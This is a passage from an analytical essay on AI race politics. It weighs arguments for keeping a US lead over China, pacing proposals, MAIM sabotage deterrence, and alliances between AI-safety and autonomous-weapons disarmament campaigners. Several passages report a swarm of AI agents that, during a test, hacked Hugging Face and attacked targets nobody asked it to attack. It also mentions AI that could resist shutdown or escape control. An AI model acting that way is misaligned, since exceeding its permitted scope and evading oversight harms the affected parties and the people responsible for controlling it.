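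Casar told the assembly that "No one can win the AI arms race", but he did not want to wait for a treaty before acting. He argued that American safeguards would also slow China, because Chinese models benefit from American technology, and that export controls could help. His answer to the assurance problem is partly to make China less able to race, a goal he shares with strategists who want to preserve the American lead.

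Alex Sobel, an MP, introduced the British bill slightly earlier, on 8 September, with support from several parties. It would ban superintelligence in the United Kingdom and oblige the government to promote an international agreement. Miotti, whose organisation promoted the bill, reports that three days after Coxon's warning, more than 70 parliamentarians called on the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to adopt it. A bill from an individual MP seldom becomes law without the government's backing.

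In Washington, the obstacle was competition with China. Trump dismissed warnings about AI as a "hoax", and Senator Ted Cruz said that if killer robots were inevitable, he would rather they were American than Chinese. House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN shortly before the assembly that he supported guardrails, but that Congress could not impose a moratorium because the United States would "lose the race to China".

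## What defenders of a lead argue

Johnson's objection is a blunt version of an argument that the lead-preserving strategists also make, even though they fear an AI catastrophe.

Their argument has five premises:

1. Powerful AI is coming soon, whatever any one country does.
2. Whoever leads in building it will shape how the world uses it.
3. An authoritarian leader would be worse than a democratic one.
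4. Nobody can yet trust authoritarian rivals to stop.
5. A lead gives the country that holds it time to make the technology safe.

Defenders of a lead conclude that the United States and its allies should keep their lead and give up part of it to work on safety. The premise that a lead provides time for this work separates these strategists from politicians who simply want to win. Without it, the argument gives no reason to slow down.

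### From the entente to pacing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher whom Brakel was answering, made the case in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay of June 2024. In its chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he gave two reasons for staying ahead. The first was that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons, which an authoritarian government could use to conquer other countries and control its own people completely. The second was safety. If democracies and their rivals were nearly level, each would abandon caution for fear that the other would finish first, so only "a healthy lead" would leave room for mistakes.

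Amodei proposed the entente strategy a few months later, in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. In the main passage, quoted in Nonzero's *Dario Amodei Isn't the Hero We Need*, a coalition of democracies led by the United States would use export controls and advanced AI to "achieve robust military superiority", then turn it into a lasting advantage. Autocracies would get a share of the technology once they agreed to "give up competing with democracies". Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, traces the name "entente" to Amodei and the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and reports that others privately call the strategy "hegemony" or "crush China".

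By June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei was describing the coalition in more detail and in a friendlier tone. Its members would share chips and chipmaking equipment with each other and deny them to adversaries. They would coordinate safety rules, spread AI's economic benefits and defend each other with AI-powered drones and cyberdefences. Each would have to reject AI-powered repression. Democracies would join first, and other countries could follow if they met the standards, until ideally the whole world belonged. Amodei still wants to put pressure on outsiders by making it less and less attractive to stay out.

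Three months later Amodei decided that a lead was not enough. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the swarm of OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face had attacked targets nobody had asked it to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. While training continued, he wanted outside evaluators to work inside every frontier company, companies in democracies to agree on limits to the pace of progress, and democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

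According to Bauschard (2026), who disputes the argument in *The Race to What?*, Amodei also said that American companies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If the companies slowed by more, those projects could pull ahead. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that he urged democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible" by withholding advanced chips, cracking down on smuggling and preventing Chinese companies from copying American models.

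Amodei is therefore asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. Aditya Sinha, a policy specialist, complains in The New Indian Express article *Who gets to set AI's speed?* that Amodei never resolves this tension. The two aims are compatible if the restrictions slow China by more than pacing slows the United States. That will be difficult, since NDTV reports that China has kept narrowing the gap despite the restrictions.

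### Who leads and why it matters

Amodei's main evidence that powerful AI is coming is the scaling laws, the observation that AI systems improve predictably as companies train them with more computing power. In June he thought another year or two of this trend would probably produce what he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Most anti-race groups believe such forecasts and therefore see their work as urgent, but they reject the further claim that nobody can prevent powerful AI. Scaling laws describe what companies get if they spend more on computing power, and governments could still stop that spending.

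AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* criticized people who respond to a feared machine by planning to build a better one first. It argued that people worried about extinction had tended to dismiss an obvious alternative, which is to prevent anyone from building the dangerous machine. Amodei has at least considered this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. These are reasons not to want a pause, but they do little to show that governments could not arrange one. His case for infeasibility depends on how hard it would be to reach an agreement with China.

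*Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of Aschenbrenner's forecasts, finds his predictions about computing and energy more convincing than those about political coalitions. For example, commercial deals and looser export controls did not fit the security response he expected from the American government. The premise that companies will have the means to build powerful AI therefore looks safer than any premise about how governments will respond.

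Amodei uses a thought experiment to support the claim that the leader will shape the world. A government with 100 million artificial geniuses could assign 10 million each to military strategy, making drones, weapons research, and so on. He thinks a country three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

But three years is far longer than any lead either country could plausibly hold now. Most estimates put the United States several months ahead, so the comparison is little help in judging what China would gain by moving a few months in front. Defenders can reply that once AI systems design their successors, a head start of a few months might grow into an enormous difference in ability. Aschenbrenner had this in mind when he wrote that every month of lead would matter. If he was right, the leader's AI would be improving fastest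 when its developers most needed to be careful.

Bauschard, who writes about education and debate, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he objects that "lead" could mean many things. A country might have the best model while its rival has better robots, more factories or wider adoption. Building drones also takes minerals and trained engineers, which a model's high test score doesn't provide. Some figures support him. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) cites Fortune reports that the United States has 74% of the world's computing power for AI, but that Chinese open models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face last year, more than American ones. If influence comes from use, China already has a good deal of it. According to the same reports, some Chinese models can handle about 75% of the engineering tasks that one measurement company tracks, at roughly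 a fifth of the American cost.

Bauschard also argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI could escape human control while assuming, when he discusses China, that the same systems will obey whichever state owns them. Both could be true at different levels of ability, since a swarm of drones might be able to win a war but be far too limited to escape its commanders. The contradiction is more serious for superintelligence, because the more overwhelming the advantage an AI provides, the less reason there is to assume that anyone would control it. Tegmark made the same point in his reply to the entente.

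The comparison between governments is the most intuitively appealing part of the argument. Amodei fears that AI could make repression permanent. Software could infer what every citizen thinks from widely available data, and an army of drones would carry out an unlawful order that human soldiers might refuse. In one of two scenarios Anthropic described for 2028, authoritarian governments shape the rules for AI and the best models automate repression on a large scale, with the help of American chips.

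A writer in the socialist magazine Current Affairs calls this a "shockingly simplistic" division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies, and objects that Amodei is handing a terrible power to the world's most lethal military, under a president who had just invaded another country. This criticism shows how much the premise depends on democracies restraining themselves, but doesn't refute it, because the premise requires only that an authoritarian lead would be worse. Amodei largely agrees that restraint is needed. The central demand of his January 2026 essay, as The Decoder summarised it, was that democracies should use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their adversaries. In June he proposed new safeguards, partly because existing American law lets the government buy private data in bulk and analyse it. His coalition would therefore be asking new members to accept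 protections that the United States, its leading member, does not yet have.

He also expects Chinese projects to be more careless. In the passage Bauschard quotes, he says they would run the risks that American companies "are carefully preventing". But the incident that changed Amodei's mind about pacing happened at OpenAI, and he acknowledges that milder ones happened at Anthropic. Chinese companies may still be worse, but an argument that starts from accidents at American companies gives little reason to trust that those companies are careful.

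### Trusting rivals to stop

Defenders of a lead don't rule out agreements with China. Amodei wants any agreement either to have strong verification or to be so limited that cheating would not give either side an existential military advantage. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he would begin with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to help make biological weapons and a requirement to test powerful models before release. A more ambitious agreement might set a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He considers a full pause much harder, because each side would have an enormous incentive to cheat.

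The history of arms control gives him some support. The New Indian Express points out that the 1963 test ban treaty covered nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left out underground tests, which other countries could not detect from a distance. The same history also counts against Amodei's own speed limit, which he models on Cold War agreements on missile numbers. Satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions.

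Amodei thinks the restrictions could widen the American lead over the next three to five years, giving both sides more room to negotiate limits later. A government that had fallen far behind might well prefer a deal to losing, but it might also conclude that the deal would make its inferiority permanent. The first Chinese reactions reflected the second view. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Beijing dismissed Amodei's essay as a "Cold War playbook", and the state newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to preserve American hegemony and shut China out of global AI governance. Trump also rejected the slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins".

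Bauschard cites a worse possibility from a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of the magazine Foreign Policy. If Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American projects before the advantage became permanent. Brakel had made much the same objection to Aschenbrenner. Neither the report nor Brakel can show how likely such an attack is, but the entente strategy openly aims at lasting superiority, which gives Beijing a motive.

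Sinha makes a more formal criticism using a preprint from KU Leuven and FLI that models a two-player race. The result depends on the gap between the players, the size of the winner's advantage, how bad it would be to lose control, and how sure the players are that there is a prize at all. In the Subversion case, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. Sinha thinks Amodei assumes this case and draws the wrong lesson from it. On his reading of the model, the laggard stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and cutting off its chips doesn't have the same effect. Yet Amodei writes three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing information about incidents with Beijing. FLI campaigns against the race, so its involvement is a reason for caution. But the worked game in the previous section gave a similar result, since a country that feared a catastrophe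 more needed less trust in its rival before it would halt.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026), who works on forecasts at the AI Futures Project, says he wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race to superintelligence whatever happened, the United States would resume, as slowly as it could without losing. Lifland would use the lead to obtain an agreement, whereas Amodei wants to enlarge the lead first. The two wings can still overlap considerably, since Lifland's fallback is a version of what Amodei already recommends.

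### A lead as a safety budget

The claim that a lead gives the leader time for safety work is the easiest to test with numbers. Suppose making the next generation of AI safe takes S months of extra work, and the leader is L months ahead. The leader can slow down alone and stay in front only if S is at most L. If S is larger, the leader has to gain the other S − L months another way, for instance by persuading the rival to slow down or by holding the rival back.

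A gentle slowdown uses up as much of a lead as an abrupt one. If the rival continues at full speed, a developer loses a seven-month lead either by stopping for seven months or by working at half speed for fourteen.

Amodei puts S at "an extra year or two", which he thinks could greatly reduce the risk if companies spent it on alignment. He also thinks the timing matters. A pause in 2023 made little sense to him because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. On this view, the leader should save its lead until models are capable enough to be worth studying, then use it before they become too dangerous.

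In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that two leading Chinese open-weight models (whose files anyone can download) trailed the frontier by 4 to 7 months. A lead of that size would be 5 to 8 months too short for one year of extra safety work and 17 to 20 months too short for two years. But the institute tested only cyber tasks, so its estimate does not show how far China trails in AI as a whole.

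ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives broader estimates. The research organisation Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. ChinaTalk adds two months because Epoch dates models by their public release, and American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, starts from the leading American companies' roughly sixteenfold advantage in computing power, which ought to put them about 13 months ahead. It calculates that China recovers about half of this through distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers.

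| Estimate of the American lead | L, in months | One year of safety work | Two years of safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap between public releases | 7 | 5 months short | 17 months short |
| The same, allowing for unreleased models | 9 | 3 months short | 15 months short |
| If China could not follow American advances | 13–14 | 1–2 months to spare | 10–11 months short |

Only the estimate that assumes no copying covers even the shorter period Amodei wants, and the gap would take time to grow that large. Anthropic says early evidence shows its new defences have cut the data that copiers harvest by 90 to 99%, but it expects copiers to find ways round them. Hiding a model's reasoning is also less useful in programming, where the customer can still see the model's commands. ChinaTalk thinks China has copied the most in programming, and programming ability matters most for AI that improves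 itself.

The calculation so far has assumed that China keeps its usual pace when the United States slows down, but Chinese companies would slow down too if they depend on American models. If they moved at half their usual speed without anything new to copy, a seven-month lead would last through fourteen months of a complete American stop, enough for one year of safety work. Nobody knows the true figure, but ChinaTalk argues that slowing down is more compatible with keeping the lead than most people think, and that the United States could regulate without waiting for an agreement. This would help Amodei's case for pacing. It would also weaken his case for building the lead in the first place, because an American company that pushes ahead speeds up its Chinese rivals too.

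ChinaTalk also considers a delay in release, in which companies keep developing AI but hold finished models back for longer tests. If copying speeds China up by six months and American companies hold their models for an extra six months, China loses about six months of new material to copy, so the balance hardly changes. But such a delay doesn't slow development inside the companies, and it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a test.

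No single company owns the national lead. If Anthropic was only a few weeks behind OpenAI, OpenAI could not spend seven months on safety just because China was seven months behind. Amodei therefore wants companies in democratic countries to coordinate, with an exemption from competition law so that they can legally agree on limits.

Amodei's November proposals would provide much less time than he asked for in September. One is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a significantly better model to develop the next one. Lifland and his colleagues project that, if it applied to every improvement from January 2027, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by about three and a half to five. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. If it continued, the same two milestones would arrive about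 two and four weeks later, respectively. Delays like these are shorter than a seven-month lead, which makes them the easiest for the United States to adopt alone, but they would provide only a small fraction of the year or two Amodei wanted.

Lifland mainly disagrees about S itself. He thinks that getting the risk very low requires many years of slowdown, far longer than any current estimate of the lead, and so an international agreement is probably necessary. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risk "very small", but the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it. AI systems might shorten the work by doing much of the research themselves. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* calls such automation really important, but says that even AIs doing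 the research would need enough time at each stage to make the next one safe. Since nobody has a reliable estimate of S, the two wings can disagree about whether the same seven-month lead is useful.

Amodei admits to "a real tension" in gaining the lead, because a leading company has more influence over the rest of the industry but being ahead also accelerates the field. If competition among American companies brings dangerous AI forward by a year, a seven-month lead doesn't make up for the time lost. Anthropic answers that it has sometimes given up revenue and part of its commercial lead for its mission, and that rivals have copied its safety practices. That may be true, but measuring whether the copying outweighed the acceleration would be very hard.

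The limited size of the lead is much less of a problem for everyday regulation. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates that ordinary safety rules would shorten the United States' lead by only 1 to 2%, or two to four days of a seven-month lead. His estimate is rough, but the conclusion would hold even if it were several times too low, since a 10% reduction would be about three weeks.

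### Deterrence by sabotage

Another plan starts from the assumption that no country will let a rival win. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because each could destroy the other in return. MAIM works as follows:

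1. One state appears to be making a bid for AI dominance, perhaps by starting a project to build superintelligence.
2. Its rivals consider the project a threat to their survival however it ends. If the state keeps control of the system, it can dominate them, and if it loses control, they may die in the same catastrophe.
3. They find out about the project through spying and prepare to sabotage it. They might begin with covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, then attack the power supply or cooling, and in the last resort bomb the data centre.
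4. Every state knows that its rivals would do this, so none of them makes the bid.

Hendrycks and his colleagues think that something like MAIM is already the default, because large data centres are easy to find and hard to protect. They would make it more stable by getting states to agree which acts would provoke which responses, building data centres far from cities, and allowing inspections to prevent false alarms. They reject an American crash programme to reach superintelligence first, since it would invite sabotage by rivals. Their strategy also includes keeping dangerous AI and advanced chips away from terrorists, and they want the United States to compete hard, for example by making more of its own chips and drones.

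MAIM fits neither wing of the AI safety community neatly. The anti-race groups can welcome its rejection of a bid for monopoly, and *The AGI Awakeness Valley of Doom* lists both it and a treaty with China as ambitious proposals for slowing AI down. But MAIM relies on threats, and states would still compete in everything short of a bid for monopoly. Lead-preserving strategists can welcome that competition and the chip controls. They would have more trouble with the idea that a decisive lead, the goal of the entente strategy, should provoke an attack.

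Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) most closely resembles Cold War arms control, especially the 1972 treaty on missile defences, which left cities exposed so that neither side could strike without fearing retaliation. MAIM likewise works only while each country's most valuable data centres remain open to sabotage, so a government that buried or dispersed them would appear to be preparing to break out of the arrangement.

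The destruction of a city is an obvious trigger for nuclear retaliation, but a bid for superintelligence may have no equally clear moment. Companies improve their models every few months, and a rival would have to decide which improvement had gone too far. It could observe data centres only from outside, which also makes a speed limit hard to verify. Sabotage would be useless if it came too late, and if it came too early it might start a war over an ordinary commercial model. MAIM tries to manage the danger that Brakel and Bauschard describe, and whether that is safer than a treaty depends mostly on how well states can judge each other's intentions.

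### Who gains from talk of a China race

AI companies have a commercial interest in talking about a race with China. In March 2025, OpenAI sent the White House proposals for a national AI plan, asking for the freedom to train models on copyrighted material and for relief from state AI laws. It presented both as necessary for staying ahead of China. Freedom to use copyrighted material would also have spared OpenAI a great deal of expensive litigation, and relief from state laws would have suited any AI company operating nationwide.

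The Decoder reports that critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fears to limit competition, and Alberto mentions the theory that Amodei's September essay was marketing for the company's stock market listing. Anthropic certainly stands to gain from some of what Amodei recommends. Cheap Chinese models threaten its market share, and chip controls and a crackdown on copying would hurt the companies that make those models. The New Indian Express adds that safety certificates tend to keep the leading companies on top, because they can obtain the certificates most easily.

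This evidence shows a motive, and in OpenAI's case a request for specific favours, but it doesn't refute the argument. Companies' profit motives don't change whether China trails by about seven months or how dangerous an authoritarian government with the best AI would be. Sinha calls the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic in March a hole in the theory that the company is trying to capture its regulators. Amodei has also asked for mandatory tests and a government power to block his own products, which would be odd if he cared only about revenue.

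A commercial motive is still a good reason to ask for figures when a company cites China. Most current estimates put the US lead at less than a year, so the company has a serious case against a halt lasting a year or more. It has almost no case against safety tests and disclosure rules, which Alexander estimates would delay the United States by less than a week.

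## Whether shared premises make natural allies

A natural ally is a group whose reasons, and not only its current demands, lead to the same policies. Two neighbours who oppose a new runway, one because of the noise and the other because of the carbon emissions, will sign the same petition, but they are not natural allies. If the airport then switches to quieter aircraft, only the neighbour concerned about emissions will keep campaigning.

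Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders and Steve Bannon have found common cause against data centres. But Sanders wants a treaty with China, while Bannon wants to cut China off, so an agreement between Trump and Xi would probably please Sanders and dismay Bannon.

Anti-race groups and disarmament campaigners might be natural allies, or they might only happen to support the same demands. We can tell which by comparing their reasons and considering whether they would still agree if the facts were different.

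### Four premises in common

The case for a natural alliance rests on four premises that both movements seem to hold: competition makes everyone less safe, some technologies are unacceptable whoever holds them, voluntary promises fail without binding law, and developers carry the burden of proof. Strategists who want to preserve a lead in AI also accept parts of all four.

The two movements sound most alike on competition. The Dutch peace organisation PAX warned in *The State of AI* that an AI arms race was in its early stages and could be catastrophic for humanity unless states kept human control over weapons. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, argues that it is in no country's interest for anyone, including itself, to build a superintelligence. The strategists agree that a close race is dangerous but deny that everyone loses, because they think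 it matters enormously who wins.

Opponents of the AI race rely more than disarmament campaigners on the premise that competition creates danger. Much of their case depends on it, since a developer with no rivals could take as long as it liked over safety. Disarmament campaigners would object to an autonomous weapon even if only one country had it and nobody was trying to catch up, because it would threaten the same people.

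Both movements also reject the idea that a technology becomes acceptable in the right hands. ControlAI wants to stop superintelligence from being created "by anyone, anywhere", and *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would apply to every person or entity. Disarmament treaties make no exception for responsible democracies. In August 2026, according to Common Dreams, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Red Cross president Mirjana Spoljaric called the autonomous targeting of humans by machines a moral red line. Lead-preserving strategists disagree most sharply here, because their whole argument is about who holds powerful AI. They do accept that a few uses of AI, such as making biological weapons and automating repression, are unacceptable in anyone's hands.

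The two movements agree less than they seem to, because anti-race groups mostly think that nobody can hold a superintelligence. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, Des Browne, a former British defence secretary who has worked on multilateral disarmament, writes that a nuclear weapon is an instrument, whereas a superintelligence could improve itself, copy itself and resist being shut down. By that standard, most autonomous weapons are also instruments that governments can hold, and campaigners want to ban some of them because of what they do to people.

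The movements agree most fully that voluntary promises are not enough. Jones (2020), in *FLI’s Position on Autonomous Weapons*, argued that ethical principles were a welcome first step but too weak to govern AI. On 27 February 2026 the Pentagon rejected Anthropic's limits on military use of its models, then quickly signed a deal with OpenAI that allowed "any lawful use". Tegmark said for FLI the same day that safety and basic rights "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy" and that lawmakers should write the limits into law. Within a week, Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reached much the same conclusion and urged governments meeting in Geneva to strengthen the draft treaty on autonomous weapons.

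This premise no longer separates the two wings of the AI safety community very clearly, because Amodei also wants mandatory tests. The movements that want binding law also accept voluntary promises in the meantime. PAX asks companies to agree not to work on lethal autonomous weapons, and 5,218 people and organisations have signed the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal autonomous weapons pledge* (2018).

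Opponents of the AI race and the UN Human Rights Committee take similar positions on the burden of proof. In MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%. They argue that the nuclear industry and others take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) recounts that the committee said in 2019 that states should not develop or use autonomous weapons that lack compassion and judgement unless their use has been shown to respect the right to life.

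Amodei accepts this burden of proof for releasing a product, since he would let a government block one that failed its tests. He doesn't accept it for developing the technology, because a rival may not wait for proof. Disarmament campaigners disagree with him for another reason. Some of their objections would remain whatever proof a developer offered.

### Bans that end and bans that do not

FLI's 2025 statement would lift the prohibition on superintelligence once its conditions about safety and public support were met. Scher and colleagues are more specific about safety. They suggest that alignment researchers should have a years-long record of success, that experts should agree their methods work, and that strong controls on misuse should be in place. A globally monitored project could then proceed with caution. They think this might take decades, but they say they aim to prevent *premature*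 superintelligence, which implies that there could be a right time to build it.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, finds that most proposals to limit AI development envisage the limits eventually ending. He contrasts them with a set of earlier treaties that includes the Biological Weapons Convention and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. These deal mainly with states that want to leave early, and none sets conditions for the whole treaty to lapse. That makes sense for a humanitarian ban, because the campaigners who wrote about burns and fallout did not want a ban that would last only until nuclear weapons became safe to use.

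The clearest example of a permanent objection is the argument from human dignity, the principle that every person has an inherent worth that nobody may violate. Human Rights Watch and Harvard's clinic argue that autonomous weapons would violate human dignity because the weapons cannot understand the value of a life and subject people to digital dehumanisation. In a passage quoted by Common Dreams, they write, "The dignity critique is not focused on the systems generating the wrong outcomes." Their concern would remain even if the weapons made no mistakes, which they consider extremely unlikely.

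*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, sets out the argument against banning fully autonomous weapons that frightened or angry soldiers kill civilians, and that a well-programmed machine might follow the laws of war more consistently. If it did, a ban would result in the deaths of some people whom the machine would have spared. Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch, who campaigned for a ban, conceded in 2014 that greater autonomy could have military and even humanitarian advantages. But in *The need for a preemptive prohibition on fully autonomous weapons*, he still considered full autonomy a step too far, a position that someone who counts only deaths will find hard to accept.

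Critics can also ask why the dignity objection applies to autonomous weapons in particular, since an artillery crew firing at a grid reference also knows nothing about the people there. The best answer is probably that with artillery, someone in the chain of command chose to fire, could have refused, and can be put on trial. This answer relies on responsibility as much as on respect, and it is weaker for soldiers who approve targets from a screen.

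Better technology could weaken parts of the case for disarmament. Human Rights Watch lists six human rights obligations and principles that autonomous weapons would threaten. Improved sensors and training data might reduce the risk of shooting a peaceful protester or singling out an ethnic minority, but it is much harder to see how they would make a machine respect anyone's dignity or give victims someone to hold responsible.

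Similarly, some anti-race positions go beyond "until safe". FLI's condition about public support has nothing to do with engineering, PauseAI accepts that its pause might become permanent, and Finke cites Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, as proposing that nobody should ever develop certain levels of AI. FLI also has a moral position on weapons. Its 2018 pledge says people should *never* leave the decision to take a human life to a machine, and separately argues that such weapons would be destabilising.

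The two kinds of ban could look identical in practice for a long time. If alignment takes decades, most of today's campaigners will have retired before anyone can claim to have met the conditions. The difference would matter a great deal then. Finke expects companies to put substantial effort into meeting the conditions for relaxing a limit, whatever the purpose of those conditions, while others might spend money on keeping the limit after the danger had passed. He argues that to judge between them, the signatories would need to agree on the reason for the agreement as well as its goal. A coalition that had postponed that discussion would have to hold it during the dispute over whether to relax the limit.

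### The exemption for defence

Some anti-race groups want to leave military AI alone, which is a more immediate problem. ControlAI has shown congressional offices from both parties a draft bill that would prohibit superintelligence while, in Miotti's words, "ensuring other AI development for defence and competitiveness continues". A government could comply with the ban and still build drones that use less advanced AI to choose their own human targets.

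ControlAI also drafted the bill that Alex Sobel introduced in the British parliament. According to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the bill covers systems that could seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because they can displace or subvert the human authorities. Sobel told MPs that a superintelligence would be a "rogue power stationed inside our data centres". Browne likewise presents a ban as the way to protect British sovereignty. These arguments are about the security of the state, and humanitarian disarmament began as a deliberate alternative to such arguments.

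Miotti comes close to the campaigners' language in one place. He writes that the international security system assumes humans ultimately make the decision to take lives, and that superintelligence would overturn this assumption. A disarmament campaigner would reply that autonomous weapons are already overturning it, and would ask why he exempts them.

Shared premises don't necessarily make the two movements natural allies, partly because they mean different things by control. Anti-race groups worry that people could lose the ability to correct an AI system or switch it off. Disarmament campaigners use "meaningful human control" to mean control over each use of force. A general who can recall a fleet of drones at any moment has control in the anti-race sense, even if the drones select and kill a hundred people without anyone considering any of them individually. Aguirre's Keep The Future Human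 proposes banning only AI that is highly autonomous, general and capable all at once. A cheap drone is autonomous but narrow, so the ban would not cover it. Aguirre does add that a tool is not necessarily safe, and gives a chainsaw as an example.

The exemption probably makes it easier for ControlAI to win over legislators who want strong armed forces. It may also help the cause attract people like Browne and Admiral Mullen, who both signed the 2025 statement. A signature shows only that someone supports the demand. A retired officer may sign because an uncontrollable AI would threaten his country, and a nationalist because it would threaten American sovereignty. Neither concern is a reason to support limits on American drones.

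Mixed motives are normal in disarmament too, as the Harvard clinic's advice to stress enemy arsenals shows. Not all the defence ministries that supported the landmine ban did so out of compassion. But the landmine campaigners wrote the treaty around their own humanitarian reasons, so a general who supported it for military reasons still had to destroy his mines. ControlAI has written the security reasons into its text, and people who join for humanitarian reasons get nothing extra.

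The Future of Life Institute is much closer to the disarmament campaigners on weapons. It considers autonomous weapons immoral as well as dangerous. It wants to ban those that target people, behave very unpredictably or operate beyond meaningful human control, and to regulate the rest. Stop Killer Robots wants nearly the same treaty. Jones also linked the two causes, describing autonomous weapons as an early test of whether countries can avoid an AI arms race. If they fail it, she found it nearly impossible to see how they would avoid a reckless race to AGI.

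Even so, FLI's reasons for wanting a weapons treaty could differ from the campaign's. If the treaty matters partly as a rehearsal, a weak one that got Washington and Beijing used to negotiating might be worth having, but it would not be for a victim's family. Jones also considered AI that supports human decisions an acceptable military use, provided people keep control. Stop Killer Robots has worried about these systems since it widened its mandate in 2025.

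### Present harms and extinction

Some critics of the AI industry think that talk of extinction damages the work of disarmament campaigners. Joy Buolamwini, whose Gender Shades research exposed algorithmic bias in leading technology companies' products, made the best-known statement of this view in *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist* (2023), an extract from her book that appeared in MIT Technology Review. She argues that AI systems already hurt people. Police misidentify suspects with them, and hospitals, landlords and employers use them to turn people away. When prominent people say that hypothetical dangers matter more, she says, money and legislators' attention move away from these victims. She adds that companies that truly feared extinction could show it by not releasing the tools they claim to fear.

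Buolamwini recommends the protections that Stop Killer Robots has long demanded, and she doesn't oppose banning deadly AI. She praises the campaign for addressing lethal uses without "the hyperbolic jump" to machines that destroy humanity. She therefore presents the disarmament campaign as an alternative to the extinction movement rather than its partner. She was speaking for herself, and her praise doesn't show that the campaign shares her view of the AI safety community.

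The weak part of her argument is the claim that existing systems are more dangerous than hypothetical ones "because they are real". That can't be right as a general rule, and the campaign she admires did not follow it. In his essay, Goose called for a *preemptive* ban on weapons that he described in the conditional tense. If it was reasonable to campaign against killer robots before armies had them, the objection to campaigning against superintelligence has to be that superintelligence is far less likely or much further off. That is a question of evidence, and the evidence has changed since 2023, because a swarm of AI agents has now broken out of a test and hacked a company.

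Her claim about attention is harder to dismiss. In Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which promotes ethical AI, made the same complaint about the 2023 extinction statement, calling it "self-serving hype". An essay in Noema listed military misuse among the pressing risks that a focus on rogue superintelligence could crowd out. None of these critics measured whether attention was being diverted. Attention may not be fixed, since a frightened legislator may become more interested in regulating AI generally. Dan Hendrycks, whose organisation published the statement, replied that it would be reckless either to ignore present harms or to prioritise them exclusively. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice published a joint letter asking for American policies that would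 address both present harms and future risks.

Supporters of a halt argue that a single moratorium would serve people with different concerns. Scher and colleagues argue that stopping the development of more powerful AI would also reduce the risks of mass unemployment, misuse and instability between states, so people may support a halt without worrying about misaligned AI. For example, an illustrator who fears for her job and a researcher who fears extinction can both want the next model delayed.

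This works for harms that more powerful models would cause or worsen. It does little for people harmed by systems already in use, because MIRI's draft preserves access to current AI and explicitly protects narrow applications. The draft gives self-driving cars as an example of a beneficial use, while Buolamwini lists those with faulty pedestrian tracking among the systems that can already endanger lives. The draft would also do little about most autonomous weapons or the software that rejects rental applicants, because neither needs a frontier model. People who care about present harms would have good reason to support a moratorium, but they would need a second law to address most of their concerns.

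### Four cases

The four hypothetical cases below change the facts to show how far the reasons overlap. Where a group has not addressed a case directly, its verdict is inferred from its general position.

| Case | Anti-race groups | Disarmament campaigners | Lead-preserving strategists |
|---|---|---|---|
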